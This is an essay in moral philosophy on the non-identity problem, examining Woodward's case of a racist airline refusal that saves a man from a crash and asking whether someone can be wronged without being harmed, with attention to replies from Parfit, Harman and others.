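# Woodward's airline case: being wronged without being harmed in the non-identity problem

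## The non-identity problem, and the difference between harming and wronging

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that determine who will exist. In a non-identity case, a choice gives someone a life that is worth living but has a serious drawback, and any other choice would have meant that this person never existed. Many people believe such choices can be wrong, but it is hard to say why, since the person with the drawback has lost nothing. In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward suggested an answer, arguing that an act can violate someone's rights without leaving that person worse off. In one of his examples, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the flight then crashes, killing everyone aboard.

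Derek Parfit, Thomas Schwartz and Robert Adams each discovered the non-identity problem independently, in publications of 1976, 1978 and 1979, according to Magnusson (2019), in *Introduction*. Parfit (1984) named it in *Reasons and Persons*, where he also argued that an appeal to rights could not wholly solve it. Woodward set out to answer that book in "The Non-Identity Problem", published in *Ethics* in 1986 (pages 804 to 831, according to PhilArchive). Parfit (1986) replied in the same issue, in *Comments*, and Woodward responded with "Reply to Parfit" in *Ethics* in 1987.

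### Wilma, and why her child would have been someone else

David Boonin gives an especially clear example in his 2014 book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*. Wilma wants a baby. Her doctor tells her that if she conceives now, her child will have a disability that can't be cured or eased. It will clearly lower the child's quality of life, but the life will still clearly be worth living. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a healthy child. The pill has no side effects and her insurance pays for it. Wilma finds this a bit too inconvenient, throws the pills away and conceives at once. Her daughter, Pebbles, is blind. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different, sighted child, whom Boonin calls Rocks.

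The timing of conception complicates the natural thought that Wilma has done something bad to Pebbles. Every person grew from a particular egg and one particular sperm out of millions, so if a couple conceives at a different time, they have a different child. Parfit calls this the Time-Dependence Claim: if a person's parents had not conceived them when they did, that person would never have existed. He quotes a woman who was fascinated by the question of who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and observes that she overlooked the answer, "No one".

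Parfit then weakens the claim a little. Within the same few days, a couple would conceive from the same egg, but a delay of even a few seconds would almost certainly involve a different sperm. Parfit thinks there may be no answer to whether that child, who would share some of the first child's genes, would be the same person. To avoid relying on an answer, he claims only that a person would never have existed if their conception had not fallen within a month of its actual date. The two months in Wilma's case exceed that limit, so this doubt does not affect it.

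The claim concerns what would in fact have happened, which is why philosophers who disagree about the nature of personal identity can all accept it. Some hold that Kant had to come from the very pair of cells he came from. Others hold that being Kant is a matter of having written the *Critique of Pure Reason* and so on, in which case Kant could, in principle, have had different parents. But even they would have to admit that, if Kant's mother had not conceived him, nobody else would actually have come along and written that book. (The alternative is to believe that history would have provided a substitute.)

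The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes later proposals on which Pebbles and Rocks could be the same person despite their different genes. Boonin's reply in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (2019) looks sufficient. People who think Wilma acts wrongly still think so when told to assume that the sighted child would be somebody else, so rejecting that assumption cannot explain their judgment.

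The problem in Wilma's case also arises in public policy. A government's choice of energy or economic policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, and Parfit thinks it plausible that after three centuries nobody alive would have existed if the government had chosen differently. He asks readers whether they would exist if nobody had invented the railway or the motor car.

### From "not worse off" to "not wrong"

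Boonin presents the problem as an argument with five premises, each plausible, and a conclusion that hardly anyone likes. In slightly simplified wording:

1. By conceiving now instead of waiting, Wilma does not make Pebbles worse off than Pebbles would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms a person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Wilma's choice harms nobody other than Pebbles.
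4. **An act that harms no one wrongs no one.**
5. An act that wrongs no one is not morally wrong.

So Wilma does nothing morally wrong. The fourth premise is in bold because it is the one Woodward attacks.

The first premise comes from the Time-Dependence Claim and the stipulation that Pebbles has a life worth living. Parfit shows that the premise does not depend on whether bringing people into existence can benefit them. If it can, Wilma has benefited Pebbles. If it cannot, a life worth living is still no worse for Pebbles than never having existed, so she is not worse off in either case.

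Parfit answers the objection that Wilma has made things worse for *her child* by arguing that the phrase "her child" is ambiguous. He gives the example of a general who always makes his own side the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles, or by deserting to the enemy whenever he is about to lose, which takes no military skill. Wilma could have made "her child" better off only in something like the second way, by having a different child. That may still be a reason for her to wait, but waiting would not have helped Pebbles, and a complaint on behalf of Pebbles has to concern what happened to Pebbles.

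The second premise defines comparative harm ("harm" for short). Kershnar (2015), in a review of Boonin's book, divides the idea into two parts. First, an act harms someone only if they are worse off than in another scenario. Second, that scenario is what would have happened if the agent had not acted. A hard life is therefore not enough for harm. If Pebbles had been born sighted and Wilma had then blinded her, Wilma would have harmed her, because Pebbles would otherwise have kept her sight. In the original case, Pebbles would not have existed without Wilma's act.

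The third premise serves mostly to rule out an overlooked victim. Kershnar does find a candidate in the taxpayer, and he estimates the extra cost of educating a blind child at $650,000. But he also recognizes that if Wilma is rich and refuses all public money, most people will still think she acts wrongly, so the cost to taxpayers isn't what bothers them.

### Harming and wronging

The first three premises concern only how well or badly people's lives go, but the fourth introduces the idea of wronging someone. To wrong a person is to act against what is owed to that particular person, who then has a complaint of their own. This complaint distinguishes wronging someone from merely doing something wrong, since an act might be wrong because it makes the world worse, even if no particular person is entitled to resent it.

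*Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* makes good use of this distinction. Theories that judge acts by how good their outcomes are can often explain why people in Wilma's position act wrongly, because the outcome is worse overall. They have much more trouble explaining how anyone in Pebbles's position could have been wronged, since the outcome is not worse for her. A philosopher who thinks Pebbles has a grievance has to appeal to claims that people hold against one another and that do not reduce to how well off everybody ends up.

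Kershnar gives an example in which someone seems to be wronged without being harmed. David, a rich man, owns many clothes that no longer fit him and that he would not miss. A thief takes one of his shirts. The thief has violated David's property right, and David can complain of it, but his life goes exactly as well as it would have if he had kept the shirt. Someone can also be harmed without being wronged. A woman who turns down one suitor and marries another may leave the first with a much worse life, but she has not violated any right of his.

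A defender of the fourth premise could say that David is slightly worse off because he has one fewer shirt. This seems far-fetched if well-being means how a person's life goes for them, but the loss is so small that people may not trust their judgment about it. A clearer test would be an act that violates a right but leaves the victim far better off, and Woodward looked for cases of this kind.

Even a perfect example of that sort would not settle the argument about Wilma. Gardner, in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, a review with the same title as Boonin's book, points out that the fourth premise is more general than it needs to be. The conclusion would still follow from a premise about this case alone, that if Wilma's act harms no one then it wrongs no one. The shirt example does not bear on that narrower claim. Rejecting it requires showing that Wilma violates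 one of Pebbles's rights, or treats her unfairly or with disrespect, which Boonin denies.

### The person-affecting principle

The last premise is that there is no moral wrong unless somebody has been wronged. It is closely related to the person-affecting principle, the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person who does or will exist. In *A Reply to Sterba*, Parfit (1987) states the principle as a claim about acts, that none is wrong unless it is bad for somebody who at some time lives. He had given a shorter version about outcomes in *Reasons and Persons*, "what is bad must be bad for someone".

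If "bad for" means "harmful to", the principle implies that Wilma did nothing wrong as long as she harms nobody. But if an act can also be bad for a person by wronging them, someone could accept the principle and agree that Pebbles is no worse off, yet still hold that Wilma did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of such replies, including Woodward's.

Parfit thinks we should reject the principle, at least in the part of morality concerned with human well-being. His main evidence is a choice between two medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would test women who are already pregnant and treat a condition that would otherwise handicap the child. The second would test women before they conceive and tell some of them to wait two months, until a condition that causes the same handicap has passed. With either programme, 1,000 children a year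 would be born healthy instead of handicapped. Cancelling the first would be worse for the children doctors could have cured, whereas cancelling the second would be worse for no one, since the children born handicapped would otherwise never have existed. Parfit nevertheless judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, and infers that it makes no moral difference whether the bad effect is bad *for* anybody.

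Parfit supports this judgment with an argument as well as intuition. Whichever programme the planners cancel, just as many people will have the handicap. Doctors could have cured the people in one group, but those people do not know this and are no worse off than the people in the other group would have been. Parfit argues that they also have no stronger claim to a cure, because treatment would merely have made them luckier. But the case concerns how to spend a health budget, which is a question about outcomes. A person could call the programmes equally good and still think that a child whose curable condition went untreated has a grievance that the other child lacks. Parfit limits his conclusion to what he calls beneficence, our general moral reason to benefit people and protect them from harm, and says that it does not apply to special obligations such as those created by promises. He therefore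 needs separate arguments to rule out a complaint based on rights.

The conclusion about Wilma, which Boonin calls the Implausible Conclusion, may also be worse than it sounds. As Gardner says, an act can be "not wrong" even if there was some moral reason against it. Somebody who misses lunch with a friend to save a drowning child has done nothing wrong, but may still owe the friend an apology. Reasoning like Boonin's would show that Wilma has no moral reason at all to take the pills, not even a weak one that her convenience outweighs. That is harder to believe than the claim that she is, on balance, permitted to throw them away.

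### The main ways out

Boonin accepts the conclusion that Wilma does nothing wrong. Parfit judges outcomes impersonally, proposing that if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Another response is to revise the notion of harm, so that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain or disability, counts as harming them even if they could not have existed without it. Woodward appeals to rights and holds that people in Pebbles's position may have a complaint even though nobody has made them worse off.

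## The airline case: Smith is refused a ticket and the plane crashes

In Woodward's case, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a flight because of Smith's race. The plane then "crashes, killing all aboard". On the natural reading, the agent does not know this will happen. The refusal saves Smith's life, since he would otherwise have been on the plane, but Woodward holds that it still violates Smith's right against racial discrimination. If so, an act can wrong someone while leaving him far better off. This is a much stronger result than the theft of an unwanted shirt could support.

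### Where the example comes from

Woodward cites "Adams" for the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is almost certainly Robert Merrihew Adams, one of the discoverers of the non-identity problem, who had published a very similar example seven years earlier. Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, was defending God against the charge of treating people unfairly by letting them suffer. Part of his defence is that people owe their existence to earlier evils. (Without the First World War, he says, his own parents would probably never have met.)

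Adams extends this defence to evils that happen during our own lives by imagining a society where only a minority want children, and everyone else pays towards raising them. A taxpayer might complain that this burden is unfair. Adams answers that the taxpayer would never have been born if earlier generations had not carried the same burden, so it is hardly unfair to ask him to carry it too. He thinks something similar holds for God's policy of permitting evils.

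But Adams restricts this argument to benefits that are part of the policy's purpose. Suppose a policy happens to keep you off a flight that crashes. Adams says your escape "has no tendency to rebut charges that continuing the policy is unfair to you".

Woodward seems to have taken the plane and the accidental rescue from Adams. He added the racist ticket agent, which helps because hardly anyone doubts that racial discrimination violates a right. The borrowing is slightly odd, since Adams disagrees with Woodward about future people. In the same article, Adams imagines that we leave no oil or coal for the people of 2140, and finds it hard to see how we could have injured them or treated them unjustly if their lives are worth living. He still thinks we should conserve fuel, chiefly out of concern for the kind of society we leave behind. Adams therefore accepts that people can have a complaint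 about an act that accidentally saved them, but not about an act that brought them into existence.

### The argument from specific interests

Woodward begins by asking what is wrong with racial discrimination. His answer is "that it is unfair and that it stigmatizes", and he adds that it can be wrong for this reason "regardless of how it affects" the victim's other interests. The agent's treatment of Smith at the ticket desk is already unfair and stigmatizing before the plane takes off, and the later crash does not change that.

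Woodward holds that people have several specific interests, and rights that protect them, and that these interests do not reduce to a single interest in being as well off as possible. Smith has an interest in making his trip, in staying alive, and in buying things on the same terms as everybody else. The right against discrimination protects the last of these. The refusal turns out to save his life, but that benefit does nothing for his interest in equal terms, so it does not cancel the violation of his right.

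Some philosophers would resist this step. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought our concepts commit us to the view that a person's interests can be "summed up or integrated into one emergent personal interest". Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, replies that this is far from evident. But Woodward does not need to win that dispute, because a right can protect one part of a person's good even if all the parts add up to a total. Suppose a borrower fails to repay a friend £50 on the agreed day. The friend would have spent the money on a train to the races and lost another £500 there, so he ends up £500 richer than if the borrower had paid on time. His gains and losses are all in pounds and can easily be summed, yet the borrower still owes him £50.

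A more serious worry is that a philosopher could invent a specific right to make any act count as wrong. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, objects that Woodward's claims about which rights exist look ad hoc, because he reaches the correct verdicts without explaining why people have some rights and not others. This objection has some force against the rights Woodward assigns to future people, but little against the airline case, where the right was familiar long before the example.

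Woodward also has a companion case, which Harman describes as similar to one of her own. In Harman's version, a man suffers greatly in a Nazi concentration camp, but the experience enriches his character and deepens his understanding of life so much that his life goes better overall than it would have otherwise. He does not wish that the Nazis had left him alone, though he may well wish that they had imprisoned nobody. The Nazis still clearly wronged him. Harman admits that such people must be highly unusual, but the argument requires only that the case be possible.

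### Was the refusal a bad bet for Smith?

An obvious objection to the airline case is that the agent couldn't have known the plane would crash. As far as anyone could tell, he was only depriving Smith of a trip. Perhaps he wronged Smith because the refusal was an expected harm, meaning a loss of well-being judged by the probabilities at the time. The crash was a fluke and doesn't change whether the refusal wronged him.

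To illustrate the objection, suppose the trip is worth 10 units of well-being to Smith, dying would lower his well-being by 1,000,000 units, and the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 million. The risk of death lowers the expected value of flying by 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1 units, so refusing him a ticket lowers his expected well-being by about 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 units. But because the plane crashes, the refusal raises his actual well-being by 1,000,000 units.

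This lets a defender of "no harm, no wrong" concede that an act may wrong someone without in fact making him worse off, but still claim that an act wrongs a person only if it lowers that person's expected well-being. The airline case as Woodward tells it does not refute this weaker claim. That matters for the larger argument, because Wilma's decision to conceive at once did not lower Pebbles's expected well-being, since Pebbles had no chance of a better life if Wilma waited.

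Changing the odds tests the weaker claim. With these numbers, refusing Smith lowers his expected well-being only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 100,000. At that point, the expected loss from the risk of death equals the value of the trip. Suppose that a minor fault has raised the chance to 1 in 50,000. The agent tells his white customers about the fault and lets them decide, and most of them buy tickets anyway, but he refuses Smith because of his race. Flying would now give Smith an expected loss of 20 units from the risk and a gain of 10 from the trip, so the refusal raises his expected well-being by 10. The weaker claim therefore implies that the agent has not wronged him, which is very hard to believe. The agent let the other customers choose whether to take the risk, but denied Smith that choice for a reason unrelated to his safety. It would be strange if Smith's complaint disappeared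 once the chance of a crash rose above 1 in 100,000.

In the most extreme version, the racist agent knows for certain that the plane will crash. This version matters because people who make choices like Wilma's can usually foresee that the child will have a life worth living. It supports Woodward less than one might expect, because selling Smith a ticket would knowingly send him to his death, so the agent ought to refuse. Smith can still resent the agent's reason for turning him away and anything insulting the agent said, and he can ask why nobody warned the passengers. But he can't sensibly complain that the agent should have sold him the ticket. His remaining complaint is more about the agent's attitude than about the refusal.

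The same change does less to weaken the camp case. Harman reports Woodward's view that the Nazis would have acted wrongly even if they had intended the benefit and acted for the prisoner's sake. He thinks that aiming at a benefit makes very little difference to whether an act is justified, though it might affect how much we blame the person who does it. Harman agrees with this verdict on the case. She imagines captors with a rare insight into the future and a perverse wish to improve their prisoner's life, and judges that they would still have no business imprisoning him.

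Harman also draws a distinction that helps explain why the two cases differ. Preventing a worse harm justifies harming someone much more easily than an accompanying benefit does. A surgeon may cut a patient open to save her from death, but nobody may lock a man in a camp to make him wise. Once the agent knows about the crash, the airline case is closer to the surgery, because refusing the ticket prevents a death.

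Paul Hurley and Rivka Weinberg give a gentler example of a foreseen benefit in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* An accomplished plastic surgeon anaesthetises a woman in her sleep, without asking her, and greatly improves her appearance. He meant to benefit her, and she may even agree that he did, but he has wronged her. The example counts against the expected-harm objection because he wronged her even though the surgery could be expected to benefit her. This holds even if, as a critic could say, the only problem is the missing consent, which is also central to Parfit's main reply to Woodward.

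### Humiliation, and what tort law would do for Smith

Another objection is that the refusal did harm Smith. Being turned away because of one's race is humiliating, and it may leave a person anxious or insecure for a long time. Perhaps this is why it seems so clear that the airline wronged him.

Hurley and Weinberg mention these injuries themselves, in a comparison with tort law, under which people sue over injuries others have caused them. Someone who carelessly pollutes your drinking water is liable for your illness even if you weren't yet alive when he did it, and even if you gained in some other way. Hurley and Weinberg quote the legal theorist Arthur Ripstein, who says that a person who exposes another to a risk that "ripens into injury" is responsible for the injury even if the victim comes out ahead on balance. By the same reasoning, they hold the airline liable for Smith's humiliation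 and anguish, and they treat his escape from death as irrelevant to that liability.

The comparison supports Woodward on one point by showing that a well-established practice does not let a large accidental benefit cancel a smaller injury. But it cannot show that an act may wrong someone without injuring him at all, because the victim in this kind of lawsuit must identify an injury. It also leaves open whether morality works like tort law. Hurley and Weinberg recognise that someone could accept their account of the law but reject the same structure in ethics.

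Even if the refusal humiliates Smith, it does not harm him in the comparative sense. Suppose the humiliation lowers his welfare by 1,000 units and not dying raises it by 1,000,000. He is still 999,000 units better off. The objection can only be that the refusal set back one of his interests, which Woodward can accept.

The case can also be changed so that Smith isn't humiliated. Suppose the agent lies and says that the flight is full, and Smith goes home untroubled and never learns the real reason. The agent has still discriminated against him, and Smith still seems to have a complaint, though he doesn't know it. The refusal is still unfair, but it is not obvious that a secret refusal stigmatises anybody, so that part of Woodward's explanation looks weaker here.

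Cases like this one matter to theorists of discrimination for their own sake. In *Born Free and Equal*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because discriminatory acts are harmful. Slavny and Parr's *Harmless Discrimination* (2016) argues against this account. In the lying agent's case, a harm theorist might point to harm to other people, for instance by saying that agents who get away with discrimination are likely to do it again. That would be a reason to condemn the agent, but it would not give Smith a complaint of his own. Or the theorist might say that unequal treatment is bad for Smith in itself, whether or not he notices. But then wronging a person would automatically count as harming him, which would make the connection between harm and wrong trivial.

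### A broken leg and another doomed plane

Feinberg discussed a very similar case, also in 1986, to test his account of harm. A cab driver taking a passenger to the airport drives negligently and hits another car. The passenger breaks his leg and misses his flight, which crashes soon after take-off, killing everyone. It is common sense that the driver harmed the passenger, but on a comparative test he apparently did not, because the passenger would have died without the accident.

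Feinberg tried to keep the comparative test and still get the common-sense answer. He argued that between the car accident and the plane crash, the passenger was worse off than he would have been with careful driving, which is enough for the driver to have harmed him. He also argued that it is fair to hold the driver responsible for the lasting injury, since only a fluke cut short the time the passenger was worse off.

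Perry finds this unconvincing, and he seems to be right. If harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, there is no good reason to consider only what would have happened before the plane crash. Even while the passenger lay in the road with a broken leg, it was already true that careful driving would have led to his death. Perry prefers to compare the victim's condition with his condition before the act. The passenger had a sound leg and now has a broken one, so the driver harmed him.

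Perry also cites a case against the comparative test that involves no lucky escape. In a Wisconsin lawsuit decided in 1927, two separate fires had joined and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Whoever started one of them left the owner no worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet it is natural to say that this person harmed him.

If Perry's test replaced the comparative one, the cab passenger would count as harmed, but it would be harder to count Smith as harmed. Smith had no ticket before he reached the desk and none afterwards, so, leaving humiliation aside, the agent has not made his condition worse than it was. The airline case, unlike the cab case, would therefore still be an example of being wronged without being harmed.

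### Harm without any comparison

Other philosophers don't judge harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In Seana Shiffrin's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a gold bar falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. She says you have been harmed, even though the gold more than makes up for it. Harman proposes that an act harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, whatever her life would have been like otherwise. She suggests that these conditions belong together because they are all worse than a physically and mentally healthy life.

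On this non-comparative account, even a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient. The operation is permissible because the reasons for it outweigh the reason against causing that harm.

Harman uses the camp case to support this view. Woodward concludes from the case that one can wrong a man without leaving him worse off, but Harman concludes that one can *harm* a man without leaving him worse off, and that this harm is part of why the act was wrong. She grants that the lack of consent matters too, but holds that the explanation must also include how awful the prisoner's experience was. That seems correct, and it makes the camp case a poor example of wrong without harm.

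The lying ticket agent is a much better example of wronging without harming. He causes Smith no pain, injury or early death. Harman offers only a sufficient condition for harm, so her account does not strictly rule out that he harmed Smith, but it gives no reason to think so. Shiffrin's view might come closer to counting the lie as a harm. As Harman summarises it, harms interfere with a person's ability to control her life through her will, and the agent did take a decision away from Smith. But if every interference of that kind is a harm, then harms are everywhere, and a passenger is harmed even when she is turned away because the flight really is full. This illustrates why critics of non-comparative harm often ask where the list of harms ends.

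Woodward himself was willing to use the word "harm" more widely. Under what he calls a "nonconsequentialist approach" to harm, he says that an act harms a person if it violates their right by bringing them into a flawed existence. The 2019 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains the fair objection that this use of the word seems artificial, and that once Woodward has shown that a right was violated, he doesn't need to show harm as well.

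"Wronged but not harmed" is a slightly misleading slogan for Woodward's position. It is accurate if harm means being left worse off, but he would reject it if harm includes the violation of a right. The definition of harm also determines which premise of the argument about Wilma he has to deny. Under the comparative definition, he denies that an act wrongs no one if it harms no one. Under the wider definition, he can accept that premise but has to deny that an act harms a person only if it makes that person worse off. Neither definition makes it easier to show that Wilma violated one of Pebbles's rights.

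## The surgeon case: Parfit's reply that people waive such rights

Parfit considered an appeal to rights in *Reasons and Persons*, two years before Woodward's article appeared. He imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life. This affects him throughout his life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Someone might object that the girl violates her child's right to a good start. Parfit answers that, even if the child has this right, he might well waive it. To waive a right is to give it up, so that an act that would have violated it no longer does.

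Parfit takes his evidence from a letter to *The Times*. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote that his mother had been only 14 when she had him. He conceded that her youth had made his childhood difficult for them both, but he now had a good life and was outraged by the idea that he ought not to have been born. Parfit thinks the politician's remark did imply that the mother should have waited, and he agrees that she should have, because she could later have given another child a better start. But he doesn't think the reason can be that she violated the man's right, since the man was glad to be alive and could have answered, "I waive this right".

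Parfit illustrates waiving a right with a marriage proposal. He has a right to privacy, but if he asks someone to marry him and she accepts, she does not violate it. This comparison is weaker than it looks because he invites her beforehand, whereas the man wrote to *The Times* decades after his birth. People can later forgive a violation of their rights, but that doesn't usually mean no violation occurred. The man also seems to have denied that his mother had wronged him, which is different from giving up a claim against her.

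### The buried waste

Parfit relies on regret more directly in a case about energy policy. A community buries nuclear waste in places with no risk of an earthquake for the next few centuries, because this will raise its standard of living somewhat over the next hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people an incurable disease that kills them at about age 40. The policy affected who was born, so none of these people would have existed under a safer policy.

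Parfit allows that it might be wrong to harm people even when this is not worse for them, if we could have asked for their consent and didn't, because that would infringe their autonomy. But we cannot ask people who will live many centuries from now, so he says we should ask whether they would later regret what we did. These people would regret that they will die young, but not that they were born, so they would not regret the policy. Parfit later calls this kind of attitude retroactive endorsement, which means being glad afterwards that someone acted as they did. He uses it as a substitute for consent that nobody could obtain.

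Parfit admits that he cannot assume everybody would react like the man who wrote to *The Times*, and that if some people did not waive their rights, those rights might provide some objection. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on waiver. Jane has a congenital disease that will kill her painlessly at about 40, and any child of hers will have it too. Ruth has a similar disease, but it kills only males, and she could pay for in vitro fertilisation to be certain of having a daughter. She saves the money and has a son, who will die at about 40.

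The two children have equally short lives and the same rights, but Parfit thinks there is clearly a greater objection to Ruth's choice. He explains the difference by pointing to the healthy child Ruth could have had instead, but that child never exists and so has no rights. He therefore says that an appeal to rights cannot *wholly* solve the problem. A believer in rights could accept this and still say that both children have a complaint, while Ruth's choice faces a further objection. Or perhaps Jane has a better excuse, since her only alternative was to raise no child. The waiver argument is a greater threat to Woodward because, if it works, neither child has a complaint.

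### From the operating table to people not yet conceived

According to *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Parfit replied to Woodward in 1986 by pressing him to explain what makes an act a violation of someone's rights. In response to Woodward's example of Viktor Frankl's imprisonment in a concentration camp, Parfit argued that a person's rights depend at least partly on their interests. In his example, a surgeon amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. Cutting off someone's arm without their consent normally clearly violates their rights, but we do not think this surgeon has violated the patient's.

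Parfit's argument moves from the surgeon to future people roughly as follows:

1. The surgeon does not violate the patient's rights, although the patient has not consented.
2. This is because the surgeon cannot ask her, but can safely assume that she would consent, since she will otherwise die.
3. So an act does not violate a person's rights if nobody can ask for their consent but we can safely assume that they would give it.
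4. Nobody can ask people for their consent before they exist.
5. We can safely assume that people whose lives are worth living would consent to the act that led to their existence, because such a life is no worse than never existing.
6. So that act does not violate their rights.

Almost everyone will accept the first step. The second is more doubtful, because it is only one possible explanation of why the surgeon may operate. Hurley and Weinberg give a good counterexample to the general principle in the third step. While you are climbing in the Himalayas and can't be reached, someone redecorates your living room exactly to your taste. You would have agreed if they had asked, but they have still violated your rights. A defender of Parfit could reply that the decorator could have waited until you came home, whereas the surgeon's patient would have died. That seems right, but it suggests that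 the emergency helps justify the operation. The 14-year-old girl faces no such emergency on her child's behalf, because if she waits, that child never exists and so never loses anything.

The fifth step also needs more support. Parfit noticed a related difficulty in 1984. He says that if causing someone to exist can benefit them, the energy policy resembles surgery in its effects on the people it kills, because it gives them a benefit that outweighs the harm. If causing someone to exist can't benefit them, the policy is merely no worse for them, and people don't generally consent to everything that would be no worse for them. The surgeon's patient has an excellent reason to agree to the amputation, but it isn't obvious that anyone has a similar reason to agree to their own conception.

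### Woodward's answer, and what it leaves out

Woodward replied in 1987 that the surgeon does not violate the patient's rights, while the airline does violate Smith's. The surgeon case therefore doesn't show that a large benefit can make a violation acceptable, and it gives us no reason to think that Smith's escape from death cancels the violation of his right.

Hurley and Weinberg complain that Woodward does not explain why the airline violates a right and the surgeon doesn't. This is a serious gap, because the most obvious explanation supports Parfit's reply. The ticket agent could have asked Smith what he wanted, but the surgeon could not ask her patient. If that is the relevant difference, future people are more like the patient than like Smith.

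The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version of Parfit's objection that Woodward's answer does not meet. Suppose a patient arrives at hospital unconscious and needs immediate heart surgery. The surgeon may, in some technical sense, violate a right by opening his chest, but she has not acted wrongly. Parfit could therefore concede that the girl violates one of her child's rights but deny that this gives anyone an objection to what she did.

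Hurley and Weinberg argue instead that the cases differ because the surgeon acts on her patient's behalf, whereas the airline acts only for its own purposes. They draw on T. M. Scanlon's view that we should treat people only in ways allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Nobody could reasonably reject a principle against racial discrimination, and it seems equally hard to reject one that permits emergency surgery. But Hurley and Weinberg also think that a surgeon may wrong an unconscious patient if she operates only to improve her skills for profit, even though the patient benefits. This is doubtful if the operation was necessary and she did it well. The patient might think badly of her, but could hardly complain that she should have left him to die.

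A better explanation would start from what each right protects. The right not to have your arm cut off protects your control over your own body. When you are unconscious, a surgeon who does what you would have chosen respects that control as far as possible. The ticket agent does nothing comparable for Smith's interest in equal terms. Woodward could easily have given this answer, since it follows from his own view that different rights protect different interests. But he would then have to explain what each right he attributes to future people protects.

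### Does Parfit accept that the airline wronged Smith?

Parfit's argument doesn't require him to deny that someone can be wronged without being harmed, and he probably wouldn't. In the case closest to Woodward's in *Reasons and Persons*, a careless driver causes a crash and you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and the army would have conscripted you and sent you to your death if you still had both legs. The crash therefore saved your life, but Parfit says the driver is still to blame.

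Parfit explains this by saying that blame depends on predictable effects. The driver knew that he might hurt someone and could not have known that he would save you. This explanation is much the same as the expected-harm explanation of the airline case, and it fails in the same way when the refusal can be expected to benefit Smith.

But Parfit's remarks about consent offer a better explanation. He says that there is no objection to an act like surgery, which harms someone but benefits them more, provided that it does not infringe the person's autonomy. He also says that we infringe people's autonomy if we could have asked for their consent but failed to. The agent could have asked Smith whether he was willing to give up his seat because of his race, and Smith, who was trying to buy a ticket, would certainly have refused. By Parfit's own standards, Smith has a complaint, even if he is later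 glad that the agent turned him away.

This limits how far the airline case supports Woodward's argument. Parfit can agree that the airline wronged Smith but deny that this shows much about people whom nobody could have asked.

### Being glad is not the same as consenting

The airline case, however, is a problem for treating gladness as a substitute for consent. When Smith hears about the crash, he is presumably very glad that the agent turned him away, since nothing else would have kept him off the plane. If a lack of regret were enough to waive a right, Smith would have waived his. Yet he could still demand an apology from the airline. Likewise, the friend who would have lost £500 at the races is glad that the borrower did not repay him on time, but he has not cancelled the £50 debt.

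Perhaps we should instead ask whether Smith *would have* consented to being denied a ticket. The answer depends on what we imagine he knew. He would have refused consent given what anyone knew at the ticket desk, but would have gladly given it if he had known about the crash. Only the first answer fits the judgment that the airline wronged him. The surgeon's patient would probably agree to the amputation at the time and also be glad of it later, so her case does not show which of the two matters.

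The philosopher David Enoch discusses a similar patient, who arrives unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to survive. He argues that hypothetical consent can matter morally, and distinguishes two concerns about autonomy, sovereignty and nonalienation. Roughly, sovereignty is having the final say over your own affairs, and nonalienation is living in accordance with your deepest commitments. The ticket agent overrode Smith's sovereignty. A doctor cannot give an unconscious patient the final say, but she can still treat the patient in keeping with what the patient cares about.

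Now suppose the patient is carrying a signed card that refuses blood on religious grounds. The doctor reads it and gives her the transfusion anyway. Years later, the patient loses her faith and is glad to be alive. The doctor still seems to have wronged her, because she would have refused at the time. When hypothetical consent and later gladness conflict, hypothetical consent seems to matter more. But people who don't yet exist have no commitments from which we could infer whether they would consent. Parfit can appeal only to how they will feel later, and the surgeon case gives much less support to that appeal.

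Some philosophers think that consent can come afterwards. Eric Chwang defends this view against the worry that people who rely on it will discount the suffering they cause now and interfere with others too often. He replies that such interference is unjustified if they irresponsibly substitute their own judgment of the suffering for the sufferer's, and that the danger of mistakes is no reason to reject subsequent consent in principle. This is a reasonable answer to that worry, but it does not apply to Smith, because nobody has made a mistake about how Smith feels. A defender of subsequent consent would do better to say that Smith is glad but has still not consented. Parfit cannot easily say this, because he uses gladness in place of consent.

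### The Consent Principle

Parfit returned to the subject in *On What Matters* (2011), where he tried to find the most plausible version of Kant's idea that we must never treat people merely as a means. His version centres on what he calls the Consent Principle, under which it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent.

*The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) explains that you consent to an act in Parfit's sense if you would let the other person do it, supposing you had power over their choice, even if you never actually say yes. The question is then whether you would have sufficient reasons to let them. According to Hurley and Weinberg, the reasons Parfit recognises concern what would make things go better, both for you and impartially.

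Under the principle, an act is wrong if people could not rationally consent to it, but an act that passes this test may still be wrong. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent III* (2011) points out that Parfit believes people can rationally consent to some wrong acts. In Smith's case, if the coming crash counts among his reasons, he had an overwhelming reason to let the agent refuse him, so the refusal passes the test. To condemn it, Parfit would need to appeal to something else, such as his Rights Principle, which holds that nobody may do certain things to us without our actual consent.

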